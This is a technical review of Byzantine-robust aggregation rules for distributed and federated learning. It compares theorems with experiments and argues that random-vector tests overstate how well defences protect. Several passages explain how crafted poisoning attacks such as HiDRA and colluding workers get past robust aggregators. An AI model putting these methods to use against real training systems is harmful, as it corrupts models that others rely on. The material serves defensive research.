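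The theorem doesn't give an accuracy for a finite run. Its proof contains a bound on the disagreement between nodes, but the bound depends on the number of ways to remove links from the network. With ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, and at least three neighbours per node, the number of rounds before the bound starts to fall has more than 100,000 digits. Real networks agree much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show this.

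Yang and Bajwa say their test with a linear classifier meets all the assumptions, but the squared hinge loss is flat for any example that the model classifies with enough margin, so strong convexity would need an added penalty term. Their test with a convolutional neural network departs further, and they acknowledge that it "does not fully satisfy the assumptions". The loss is not convex, each node has 500 examples, and the nodes use Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, instead of plain gradient steps. Only the assumptions of identically distributed data and a redundant network still hold.

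The trimming argument still holds for the neural network, so no message can push a parameter outside the range of the honest values in a single exchange. The theorem does not limit where the models drift over many exchanges. The only support for the claim that BRIDGE protects neural networks is therefore the experiment, in which one node out of ten sent random values.

### Bounds that grow with the number of parameters

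A bound can also hold and still be too loose to protect a large model. The $\kappa$ of Allouah and colleagues doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, but the spread does, because it sums the variance over all parameters. If each parameter has noise of variance 1, the spread has length $\sqrt{d}$, and so does the permitted error, up to a constant. Some constants have also grown with $d$. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) gives a constant of order $d$ for the median after bucketing, a step that averages messages in random groups, though its constants for Krum and the geometric median do not grow with $d$. The following year, a tighter analysis by Allouah and colleagues removed the factor of $d$ for the median.

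*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) uses a stricter measure, the largest variance of the honest messages in any single direction, written $\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2$. By this measure, the median, trimmed mean and geometric median have error bounds of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}$. A group of "strong" rules achieves a bound of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}$, without the $d$.

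In the worked example, 12 colluding workers out of 50 can shift the median by 0.41 in each parameter, which is small next to noise of 1. Across 10,000 parameters, these shifts form a vector of length 41, four times the length of the gradient. The honest workers' noise along that vector has a standard deviation of only 1. A rule that examined this direction could therefore detect the attack easily, while a rule that treats each parameter separately would miss it.

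Strong rules search for such directions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the messages is at distance $z$ from the honest mean in one direction, the average moves by $\varepsilon z$ and the variance in that direction rises by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)z^2$. A rule that keeps the variance below a threshold $\xi$ therefore limits $z$ to about $\sqrt{\xi/\varepsilon}$ and the shift to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon\xi}$, regardless of the number of parameters. The best-known strong rule, Filtering, repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance and reduces the weight of the messages farthest out in that direction, until the variance falls below the threshold.

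### HiDRA and the version people could run

Finding the direction of greatest variance is slow. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, and the time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical versions of the strong rules therefore cut each vector into chunks of 1,000 parameters and process each chunk separately. In earlier experiments, these versions stopped the existing attacks.

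The HiDRA attack exploits the chunks. In each chunk, the Byzantine workers compute the honest average and all send the same vector, which is that average shifted opposite to its own direction. They make the shift as large as they can while keeping the variance below the threshold, so the rule removes nothing. The error in each chunk stays within the theoretical limit, but the errors combine across chunks, so the bound on the total error again grows with $\sqrt{d}$. A model with 320,000 parameters has 320 chunks, and its total error is about 18 times the error in one chunk.

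Choudhary and colleagues tested HiDRA with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and identically distributed data. HiDRA cut accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7% against Filtering. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and by 62 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points in the same setting. When the attackers knew only their own clients' honest vectors, the drops on the three datasets were 86, 65 and 26 points respectively. With 5% malicious clients, HiDRA still lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by more than 70 points.

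HiDRA did not refute the dimension-free bound, which holds for Filtering applied to whole vectors. Nobody could run that form of Filtering on models of this size. The only evidence for the version in use was tests against attacks it could filter out, and the theorem made those tests look more conclusive than they were.

### RandEigen

In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on HiDRA, proposed RandEigen, a strong rule that does not need to split vectors into chunks. RandEigen randomly projects each vector onto far fewer dimensions, proportional to $\log d$, which roughly preserves distances. In this smaller space, it estimates the direction of greatest variance and removes each message with a probability that rises with its distance from the mean along that direction. It repeats these steps until the greatest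 variance stops changing, then averages the remaining original vectors. It has no preset threshold that an attacker could aim to stay just below.

The table gives accuracy under HiDRA with 20% malicious clients. The image tasks had 100 clients, and the sentiment task, which fine-tuned the language model BERT, had 20.

| Task | Plain average | Filtering | No-Regret (another strong rule) | RandEigen |
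|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment (BERT) | 44.8% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 92.7% |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per aggregation, compared with more than 36 seconds for the two older rules, and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points when there was no attack.

The proof does not cover these results. It requires a malicious share of at most 1/12, while the table uses 1/5. It also assumes that removing any $5\varepsilon$ of the honest messages would barely change their mean, and at $\varepsilon = 1/5$ that would mean removing all of them. Within its range, the theorem bounds the error, in expectation, by

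$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)\sqrt{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_2}$$

which at $\varepsilon = 1/12$ is 116 times the honest standard deviation in the noisiest direction. With normally distributed honest noise of equal size in every parameter, the same share of attackers can shift the median by about $0.114\sqrt{d}$. RandEigen's guarantee becomes the better of the two only above about a million parameters. Its actual error is probably much smaller than its bound, but this too is a matter for experiments.

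Those experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything except the rule's random choices, but they tested a version of HiDRA tuned to the older rules' threshold. They attribute RandEigen's success partly to that mismatch. An attack designed against RandEigen's own stopping rule would test the claim more fairly.

Lee and colleagues also exclude attacks that cause little error in each round but reach their goal over many. In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue that limits on distance cannot rule out these attacks, because the permitted shifts add up. They also argue that reducing the limit, $\delta$, slows honest learning too. They tried three values of $\delta$ in a network of 20 users, two of them malicious, with a rule that shortens distant updates.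 At $\delta = 0.5$ the attackers made little progress, but the users learned nothing in 50 epochs even without an attack. At $\delta = 5$ the users learned quickly, but the malicious users gained almost full control of the model when they attacked.

### When a weak test is enough

A proof makes a weak test harmless if the tested system meets the proof's assumptions, the code computes the rule in the theorem, and the bound is numerically small enough to be useful. For example, suppose Multi-Krum runs with 50 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, and trains with full gradients on a smooth, strongly convex loss whose curvature is at least $\lambda$. Whatever the Byzantine workers send, the squared gradient norm ends below about $22G^2$, so the loss ends within about $11G^2/\lambda$ of its minimum. If the experimenters can show that $G$ is small, sending random vectors is a good way to check that the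 code works.

When any of these conditions fails, the experiment alone has to support the claim, and a claim about every message then requires attacks designed to break the rule. This is normal in deep learning, where most papers report a neural network's test accuracy, but the theorems discussed here bound only distances, gradients or losses.

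## Published tests that used random vectors

Yang and Bajwa tested BRIDGE in the same way as a related method they had published two years earlier, in *ByRDiE* (2017). In both papers, the Byzantine nodes only broadcast random values. ByRDiE trains a model without a server, one parameter at a time. It uses the same trimming and averaging as BRIDGE, but BRIDGE updates all parameters at once, so it needs far fewer exchanges.

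### ByRDiE and BRIDGE

The main ByRDiE experiment trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 8s, which are hard to separate. The network had 50 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, and each honest node held only 10 to 30 images. In every iteration, the Byzantine nodes sent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Ordinary decentralised gradient descent failed, while ByRDiE did better than nodes that trained alone on their own images.

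A second experiment varied the number of Byzantine nodes from one to four in a network of 20, and accuracy fell as the number rose. ByRDiE trims more when it has to tolerate more Byzantine nodes, and Yang and Bajwa attribute the decline to the sparser network and smaller pool of data that remain after trimming. Much of the decline therefore comes from the defence and would occur whatever the Byzantine nodes sent.

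They also trained a tiny neural network on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, with one Byzantine node out of ten. ByRDiE reached 95% accuracy after 19 passes over the parameters, compared with 17 for training on one machine. Ordinary decentralised gradient descent never reached 95%. They conclude from this that ByRDiE "continues to be resilient to Byzantine failures" on non-convex problems.

Yang and Bajwa tested BRIDGE on larger problems. In the first test, they spread the 60,000 training images of MNIST over 100 nodes, connected each pair of nodes with probability 0.5, and had ten nodes broadcast random vectors. The model was again a linear classifier. In the second test, they used the ten-node neural network described above and averaged the results over 100 trials.

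| Method | Linear classifier, 10 of 100 nodes Byzantine | Neural network, 1 of 10 nodes Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no faults | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Plain averaging, with faults | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Each node trains alone | 84.3% | 92.3% |
| ByRDiE, with faults | 89.2% | not tested |
| BRIDGE, with faults | 89.3% | 95.8% |

Yang and Bajwa conclude from the first test that both methods "are indeed Byzantine resilient". They conclude more cautiously from the second test that the technique "can also be applied to nonconvex machine learning tools".

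BRIDGE beats plain averaging under faults by 79 percentage points on the linear task. Plain averaging is a poor baseline here because its 10.3% accuracy is about what guessing achieves with ten digits. A node that ignores every message it receives reaches 84.3%, whatever its Byzantine neighbours send, so it would also beat plain averaging, by 74 points, without any robust aggregation.

The share of the benefit of cooperation that survives is a better measure than the improvement from 10.3%. Without faults, cooperation adds 5.5 points over training alone. When the faulty nodes send noise, BRIDGE keeps 5.0 of those points, and for the neural network it keeps 3.5 of 3.9, which is about nine tenths in both cases. A crafted attack could be judged on the same scale. If it pushed BRIDGE below 84.3%, the nodes would do better training alone.

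In the neural-network test, which had no server, a single Byzantine node was enough to ruin plain averaging. The node drew its values from the distribution that initialises the neural network's layers, so they were of ordinary size. Yang and Bajwa contrast this with server-based training, where an experimenter needs several faulty workers or very large vectors to produce an obvious effect. The faulty values were still easy to trim, because once the honest nodes nearly agree on a parameter, an independent random value almost always falls outside their narrow range, and BRIDGE deletes it.

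For the linear test, the fault is described only as "random vectors", with no distribution. The worked example showed that the mean and size of the values can decide the outcome, so another group could not repeat this test exactly.

### Gaussian vectors sent to a server

The first version of the Krum paper by Blanchard and colleagues contained proofs but no experiments. The conference version added tests in which a third of the workers were Byzantine, using either Gaussian random vectors or an "omniscient" attacker who knows the honest gradients. The conference referees were more impressed by the theory than by these tests. One objected that the datasets, MNIST and a set of 4,601 emails, were small enough for a single machine. The referee also noted that Multi-Krum ran with $m = n - f$, which assumes that the server knows how many workers are Byzantine.

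Another referee voted against the paper. Krum was well behind averaging when no workers misbehaved and ahead only when a third did, so the referee expected averaging to remain competitive at realistic failure rates. That doesn't follow, because averaging can break down with fewer faulty workers. One random vector with standard deviation 200 among twenty messages adds noise of 10 to every parameter of the average, ten times the noise of a single honest message in the worked example.

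In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie and colleagues compared more rules under the same kind of fault. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with 20 workers and replaced six of the gradients with random vectors of standard deviation 200. They repeated each run ten times with matched random seeds. Averaging failed, and they described the gaps between all the other rules as "tiny".

Within that near-tie, the geometric median and a new rule, mean around median, performed as if there were no faults. Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median were slightly slower, and Krum was among the slowest. Without Byzantine workers, the order was almost the same, except that Multi-Krum was in the leading group. The ranking under random vectors therefore mostly reflected efficiency, as in the worked example.

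Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) repeated the test in *Phocas* with the trimmed mean and another new rule, also called Phocas, and again found only tiny gaps. For each parameter, mean around median averages the $n-f$ values nearest to the median, and Phocas averages the $n-f$ values nearest to the trimmed mean.

Both papers also report harder tests. In the omniscient attack, six workers send the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by $10^{20}$. In the bit-flip test, a fault flips four bits in one worker's value for each of the first 1,000 parameters. The table combines the two papers' results on MNIST.

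| Rule | Random vectors | Omniscient attack | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | fails | fails | fails |
| Krum | slightly slower | slower | fails |
| Multi-Krum | slightly slower | small gap | fails |
| Geometric median | as without faults | bad solution | fails |
| Median | slightly slower | bad solution | works |
| Trimmed mean | slightly slower | bad solution | works |
| Mean around median | as without faults | as without faults | works |
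| Phocas | as without faults | as without faults | works |

The random-vector column distinguishes only the average from the other rules. The other two columns distinguish between the robust rules, each in a different way. The trimmed mean, which ByRDiE and BRIDGE also use, converged to a bad solution under the omniscient attack. This doesn't refute BRIDGE, since the server test used gradients instead of models and had 30% Byzantine workers instead of 10%. But it was known a year before the BRIDGE paper that a trimmed mean could succeed against random vectors and still fail against another attack.

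### Breakable rules that pass

A test distinguishes good rules from poor ones only if a poor rule would fail it. Xie and colleagues included a rule they considered poor, Medoid, which returns the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. They say Medoid is not Byzantine-resilient, citing Blanchard and colleagues, and that it performed well because the Gaussian attack is "weak enough".

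The example fits less well than they suggest, because the rule that Blanchard and colleagues showed to be breakable adds up *squared* distances, whereas Medoid, as Xie and colleagues define it, adds up plain ones. With plain distances and a majority of honest workers, the triangle inequality keeps the chosen vector's distance from the honest vectors within a fixed multiple of their spread.

The squared version would pass the test too, however. Let $R$ be the length of a random vector, which is far longer than any honest one. An honest vector is at squared distance of about $R^2$ from each of the six random vectors and comparatively close to its honest companions, so its total is about $6R^2$. A random vector is at $R^2$ from each of the 14 honest vectors and at $2R^2$ from each of the other five random ones:

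$$14R^2 + 5 \cdot 2R^2 = 24R^2$$

The rule therefore picks an honest vector in every round, by a fourfold margin, but two colluding workers could make it return a vector of their choice.

An even cruder rule would do better. Comparative gradient elimination, or CGE, looks only at the length of each message, drops the $f$ longest and combines the rest. Against six Gaussian vectors with standard deviation 200 it recovers the honest average exactly, which beats the median and Krum. Now take the noisy gradients of the worked example, which have length about 100 although the true gradient has length 10, and let the six Byzantine workers each send a vector of length 98 pointing directly against the gradient. All six are shorter than the honest messages, so CGE deletes six honest ones instead. The average of the remaining 14 has a component along the gradient of

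$$\frac{8 \cdot 10 - 6 \cdot 98}{14} \approx -36$$

where the honest average has 10. A ranking based on random vectors would put CGE at the top in a setting where a simple attack makes it climb the loss.

### What the omniscient attack measures

The omniscient attack seems to solve this problem, since it uses knowledge of the honest gradients and gives different results for different rules. Its result for the median can be explained by the size and direction of the shift it causes. With 14 honest values and six Byzantine ones all on the same side, the median moves by about 0.56 honest standard deviations, always in the direction opposite to the honest average. This reverses the sign of any entry smaller than the shift. The trimmed mean moves by about 0.65 standard deviations if it removes six values from each end. The geometric median moves by nearly half the length of the noise in one message.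 In the worked example, that is a shift of 47, compared with a gradient of 10.

The factor of $10^{20}$ makes no difference to these three rules, but it makes the attack harmless against mean around median and Phocas. Both drop the six most distant values for each parameter. The values multiplied by $10^{20}$ are the most distant, so both rules return the exact average of the honest values.

A less extreme attack reverses the comparison. In this example, the 14 honest values for one parameter sit where normal noise would put them on average, and all six Byzantine workers send a value 1.5 standard deviations below the true gradient. Phocas then keeps all six Byzantine values and discards six honest ones, five of them at the upper end. The outputs of Phocas and mean around median both fall by 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for the trimmed mean in its own worst case.

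The theorems in the Phocas paper support the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues bound the expected squared error of each rule by a multiple of the variance of an honest gradient. With 20 workers, six of them Byzantine and six values trimmed, the multiple is 3.1 for the trimmed mean and 22.4 for Phocas. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that Phocas is worse. But the experiment, in which Phocas was perfect and the trimmed mean failed, reflects the size of the attack at least as much as the quality of the rules.

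Numerical overflow may explain Medoid's failure under the omniscient attack. Each honest vector is far from six others and each Byzantine vector is far from 14, so Medoid should choose an honest vector. But squared lengths of the order of $10^{40}$ exceed the largest single-precision number, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If the code used single precision, all the totals would have overflowed and the choice would have been arbitrary.

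Xie and colleagues recommend the plain median for most applications, although it failed this test, because an omniscient attack "is hard to implement in reality". Their advice depends on a judgement about which attackers exist. The bit-flip test fits that judgement better because its fault requires no knowledge of other workers. The test still distinguishes between the rules, because it spreads the damage over different workers' messages, which defeats Krum but not the coordinate-wise rules.

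Their "gambler" test relies on the same difference. The model is divided among 20 servers, and each value that arrives at one of them has a 0.05% chance of being multiplied by $-10^{20}$. If that server holds 10,000 parameters, a message to it contains five corrupted values on average, and more than 99% of messages contain at least one. But a given parameter receives corrupted values from two or more workers only about once in 21,000 cases. The median and mean around median survived the test, while Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median did not. A random fault can therefore be a demanding test if it violates an assumption that some rules depend on. Replacing six whole gradients with noise violates only the assumption that the average depends on.

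### A random attack chosen on purpose

Several of these researchers soon designed attacks themselves. El Mhamdi, who co-wrote the Krum paper, helped design an attack on existing robust rules in the 2018 paper that introduced Bulyan, and Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published the attack *Fall of Empires* in 2019. The overview of the field by Yang and colleagues cites *Fall of Empires* and *A Little Is Enough* as examples of more sophisticated strategies, but it uses random values in its own experiments and explains why.

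In the decentralised experiment, 20 nodes, each with 2,000 MNIST images, trained a linear classifier. Two nodes were Byzantine and replaced every parameter they broadcast with a random number between −1 and 0. Plain decentralised gradient descent collapsed. ByRDiE, BRIDGE and variants of BRIDGE that used the median, Krum or Bulyan all stayed close to their fault-free performance, though the Krum variant was the least effective.

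Yang and colleagues state that this attack is "by no means the most potent in all decentralized settings". They chose it after evaluating how published attack strategies affected their set-up. That is better than picking noise by default, but they report no results for the strategies they rejected, and they don't say whether they judged an attack by its damage to plain gradient descent or to the defended methods. This matters because the attack that does the most harm to an average may be the easiest to trim. The crafted attacks they considered also target gradients sent to a server, and would need adapting to a network whose nodes exchange models.

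The same overview contains a random-vector test that did separate the robust rules. A server and 20 workers trained a convolutional network with 122,410 parameters on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 iterations. Four workers were Byzantine, sending values between 0 and 0.00001 in odd-numbered iterations and between 0 and 20 in even-numbered ones. Averaging failed. Among the robust rules, the median degraded most, followed by the trimmed mean and Krum, while Bulyan and Zeno (which gives the server its own estimate of the true gradient) were the most stable. Yang and colleagues write that this attack appears to be the most potent across the rules they compared, but that finding the best attack against all of them is an open problem.

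This attack is much stronger than zero-mean noise, even though its values are random. All the large values are positive, so in every even iteration the four workers push every coordinate of the gradient upward. With 16 honest workers and normal noise, this shifts the median by about 0.32 standard deviations of the honest values and the trimmed mean by about 0.40. In odd iterations the four vectors are almost zero, like those of the silent workers above, and Krum selects one of them unless the true gradient is at least about a quarter longer than the noise in a single message. With noisier gradients, Krum would make no progress in half of all iterations.

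The robust rules ranked differently in the two experiments. The median and the trimmed mean were the weakest in the experiment with a server, and Krum was the weakest in the network without one, as Yang and colleagues point out. The experiments used different data, models, attacks and architectures, so neither ranking shows which rules are more robust in general.

They also ran BRIDGE on the CIFAR-10 task under the same alternating attack, and found that it was competitive with the server-based rules and converged faster. They caution that the network was densely connected, with any two nodes linked 70% of the time, and that a careful comparison remains to be done. The attack is another reason for caution, because its alternation between tiny and large values exploits how server-based rules treat noisy gradients, and the Byzantine nodes sent BRIDGE the same numbers in place of models. An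 attack designed for BRIDGE would have to keep its values inside, or just at the edge of, the narrow range of the honest models' values.

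## What runs without faults measure

Most of the tests described so far include a run in which every worker is honest. If the server uses plain averaging, the run gives a reference level, such as the 89.8% that Yang and Bajwa compared BRIDGE with. If the server uses a robust rule, the run measures how much the defence impairs learning when nobody attacks. This run cannot show whether the defence works, because it contains no bad messages. Yin and colleagues note that many standard algorithms learn well without faults but become completely unreliable with them. A server that ignored every message would withstand any attack but learn nothing.

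### Where the cost comes from

Without faults, every message that a robust rule discards or discounts is honest. If all fifty workers in the worked example are honest, the average has noise of 0.14 per coordinate and the median has 0.18, as much as an average over 32 workers. Krum's noise stays at about 1. Noisier updates call for smaller steps, so training takes longer. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) prove in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* that their rule Multi-Bulyan keeps a fraction $(n-f)/n$ of averaging's speed, which is 76% for fifty workers and a tolerance of twelve faulty ones.

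Small batches can add bias as well as noise. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robust training system built on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. In its fault-free runs, the median made as much progress per update as averaging when each worker used batches of 250 images. With batches of 20, the median never reached the same accuracy. Skewed gradients are a likely reason. If a parameter's gradient is 0 on nine batches out of ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, but the median over many workers is almost always 0.

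Larger batches do not help when the workers hold different data. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example in which the workers alternately hold 1 and −1. With 21 workers, the average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median return the value held by the majority of eleven. The same ten workers are outvoted in every round because their data stay the same.

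Karimireddy and colleagues found the same effect on a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before. With twenty honest workers and unevenly divided data, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. When the workers' data came from the same distribution, every rule reached at least 97.7%. They report that, on the unevenly divided data, the three robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. Accuracy could stay above 80% only because those digits also dominated the test images, so the overall figure understates the harm to anyone who needs to recognise the rare digits.

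### AggregaThor's 19% and 43%

Robust rules also take computing time, which was the main subject of the AggregaThor experiments. Damaskinos and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 19 honest workers and set the rules to tolerate four Byzantine workers. Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes 9 seconds to reach half its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer.

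The paper's abstract presents these figures as the overhead of "weak and strong Byzantine resilience". Weak resilience means that training converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Strong resilience also requires every coordinate of the output to stay close to that of some honest gradient. The experiment measured the running time of two rules, while the evidence that they are resilient comes from proofs. The proof for Multi-Krum needs the same condition on gradient noise as the proof for Krum. With 19 workers, four of them Byzantine, the gradient must be about 9.6 times as long as the noise in one message, and the timing runs do not test whether it is.

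Part of the 19% and 43% slowdowns comes from AggregaThor itself rather than the aggregation rules, since plain averaging inside AggregaThor was already 7% slower than ordinary TensorFlow. Multi-Krum took about 11% longer than plain averaging in AggregaThor, and Bulyan about 34% longer. AggregaThor itself adds some security by stopping workers from overwriting the shared parameters directly, which TensorFlow allowed.

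The slowdown from robust aggregation also depends on the model, because aggregation takes up a smaller share of the running time when gradients take longer to compute. That share was 27% with Multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. Raising the declared number of Byzantine workers made each update faster but noisier, with the speedup arising because both rules had less to compute. All workers drew their data from the same distribution, so the runs could not measure any loss of minority data.

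The faults tested were much milder than the attacks allowed by the threat model, in which the adversary sees every honest gradient. In one test, a single worker sent corrupted data. In another, the network lost 10% of the packets on up to eight workers' links. Damaskinos and colleagues did not run a strong attack, but they estimated that finding a harmful vector that Multi-Krum would accept takes about $10^{20}$ operations per step with 100 workers and a billion parameters. They concluded that Multi-Krum can be enough against attackers with no more resources than the server.

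That estimate assumes an attacker who solves a regression problem to a precision of $10^{-9}$. The attack in *A Little Is Enough*, published the same year, needs only the mean and standard deviation of each parameter. Computing these takes on the order of $10^{11}$ operations, a billion times fewer than the estimate.

### Guessing the number of Byzantine workers

The operator's guess at the number of Byzantine workers, $\hat f$, may be above or below the true number, $f$. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that the more Byzantine workers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the analysis to every combination of $\hat f$ and $f$ below $n/2$.

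Setting $\hat f$ too low can let attackers make the aggregate as large as they like, even when the honest workers agree perfectly. Suppose 38 honest workers all send 0 and twelve Byzantine workers all send 2.8 million. A trimmed mean with $\hat f = 11$ removes the eleven largest and eleven smallest values and averages the remaining 28, so it returns 100,000. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge in this situation for any starting point and any constant step size.

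Setting $\hat f$ too high has a limited but unavoidable cost. For any rule that is robust to $\hat f \ge f$ Byzantine workers, the robustness coefficient satisfies

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

and Krum, applied after each message has been averaged with its nearest neighbours, comes within a constant factor of this bound (at most 84).

A small example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose twelve of fifty workers send 1 and the others send 0, with $\hat f = 12$. The twelve might be Byzantine, in which case the 38 honest workers agree exactly and a robust rule has to return 0. If all fifty are honest, the rule receives the same messages, so it still returns 0 and ignores twelve honest workers with unusual data. The correct average is then 0.24. The squared error is 0.0576 and the variance of the messages is 0.1824, so the ratio is 0.32, or 12/38.

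With fifty workers and no attacker, raising $\hat f$ from 12 to 24 raises the bound from 0.32 to 0.92. If twelve workers are Byzantine, the same change raises the bound from 0.46 to 1.71. The median has no $\hat f$ to set and always has the error that comes with the largest value. In the example with 21 workers holding 1 and −1, its error equals the bound for $\hat f = 10$, which is 10/11.

For training, Chen and colleagues prove that on some problems the average squared gradient cannot fall below $\hat f G^2/(n-f-\hat f)$, however long training runs. $G$ is the bound on heterogeneity introduced earlier, so overestimating $f$ should do little harm when workers hold similar data. They got results consistent with this when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean, first with no Byzantine workers and then with four that sent Gaussian random vectors.

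| Assumed number $\hat f$ | Bound with no faults | No faults, very uneven data | No faults, nearly even data | Four faulty, very uneven data | Four faulty, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.23 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 0.78 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Even random vectors exposed an $\hat f$ that was too low by one. For each parameter, all four random values fall on the same side of the honest ones with probability 1/8, and the trimmed mean with $\hat f = 3$ then lets one of them through. This affected enough parameters across the model to ruin training.

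On very uneven data, the trimmed mean with $\hat f = 4$ did better with four faulty workers than with none. Without faults, it deletes eight of the sixteen honest values for each parameter. When four workers send random values, those values make up about half of the deletions, so it deletes only about four of the twelve honest values. This probably explains much of the difference, and it means a random-vector test can understate even the harm a defence does when there are no faults.

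Researchers disagree about how an operator should set $\hat f$. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the overestimate as small as possible. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proves a similar increase in error for two newer rules, yet suggests setting $\hat f$ to the largest number the rule can tolerate. The trimmed mean lost 22 points with that choice on very uneven data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) still lists adapting to an unknown Byzantine share as an open problem.

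### How a near-average wins

Anyone who tuned $\hat f$ on the fault-free columns of the table would choose 0, which gives plain averaging and no protection. Formal definitions of robustness do not rule this out. Karimireddy and colleagues require a robust rule to return the exact average when the Byzantine share $\delta$ is zero, but they let the rule take $\delta$ as an input. Their own method, bucketing, averages messages in random groups whose size is inversely proportional to $\delta$. As $\delta$ approaches zero, all messages end up in one group and the method becomes plain averaging.

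Centred clipping has a similar setting. The rule starts from a reference vector $c$, such as the previous update, and shortens any message that is more than a radius $\tau$ away from it:

$$F = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - c)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert v_i - c\rVert}\right)$$

In the worked example, honest messages lie about 100 from the true gradient. If $c$ is close to the gradient, neither a radius of 110 nor one of 11,000 clips any of them, so fault-free runs with the two settings would be identical. But twelve colluding workers out of fifty could shift the output by up to about 26 with the smaller radius and 2,640 with the larger one.

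### The hospital study

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured both the loss a defence causes and the protection it gives on data from real institutions. Medical collaborations typically have only a few members, so assuming even one attacker can cause a large loss. With $\hat f = 1$ and no attacker, Chen and colleagues' bound is 1/49 for fifty workers, 1/5 for six and 1/3 for four.

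The study covers heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions (the TCGA data) and skin lesions at six centres (the ISIC data). Malkani trained 54,214 of the 84,344 recorded configurations. The rest were invalid because the aggregation rule needed more workers than the collaboration had. Bulyan was never valid, even with only one attacker.

To measure damage fairly, Malkani also ran each collaboration without the attacking hospital. When a large hospital attacks, the collaboration loses that hospital's honest data and also receives bad messages, so only the difference between the attacked run and the run without that hospital counts as attack damage. The table gives the scores when there is no attack but the server assumes one attacker. It also gives the damage when the largest member attacks, averaged over several attacks. The TCGA score is the percentage of comparable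 patient pairs whose survival the model ranks correctly, and the ISIC score is accuracy averaged over the types of lesion.

| Rule | TCGA score, no attack | TCGA attack damage | ISIC score, no attack | ISIC attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.0 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 8.5 |
| Centred clipping | 81.9 | 8.7 | 49.4 | 2.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.2 | 5.2 | 48.0 | −2.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.5 | 4.7 | 46.5 | 2.3 |
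| Geometric median | 79.7 | 6.9 | 44.2 | 3.3 |
| Median | 79.2 | 3.6 | 44.3 | 3.8 |
| Krum | 69.0 | 0.8 | 23.2 | −5.7 |
| Median weighted by data | 80.5 | 7.9 | 48.9 | 25.1 |

On TCGA, the rules that scored best without an attack generally lost the most under one. The rank correlation between score and damage is 0.89 for the seven unweighted rules. The TCGA test data contain only 32 deaths, so small differences there mean little. The pattern did not hold on ISIC, where centred clipping barely lowered the fault-free score and still limited the damage to 2.9 points. Malkani chose the clipping radius starting from the typical distance of honest updates, so clipping had a real effect. A rule that scores well without faults may therefore also protect well, but the score is not evidence that it does.

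The weighted median on ISIC is the clearest warning that a defence can do well without an attack and still be vulnerable to one. It weights each centre in proportion to its data, and one centre holds 53.4% of the images. That centre's value is therefore always the weighted median, so the model follows that centre alone. Without an attack, the weighted median beat the ordinary median by 4.6 points. When the dominant centre attacked, the weighted median lost 25.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary median.

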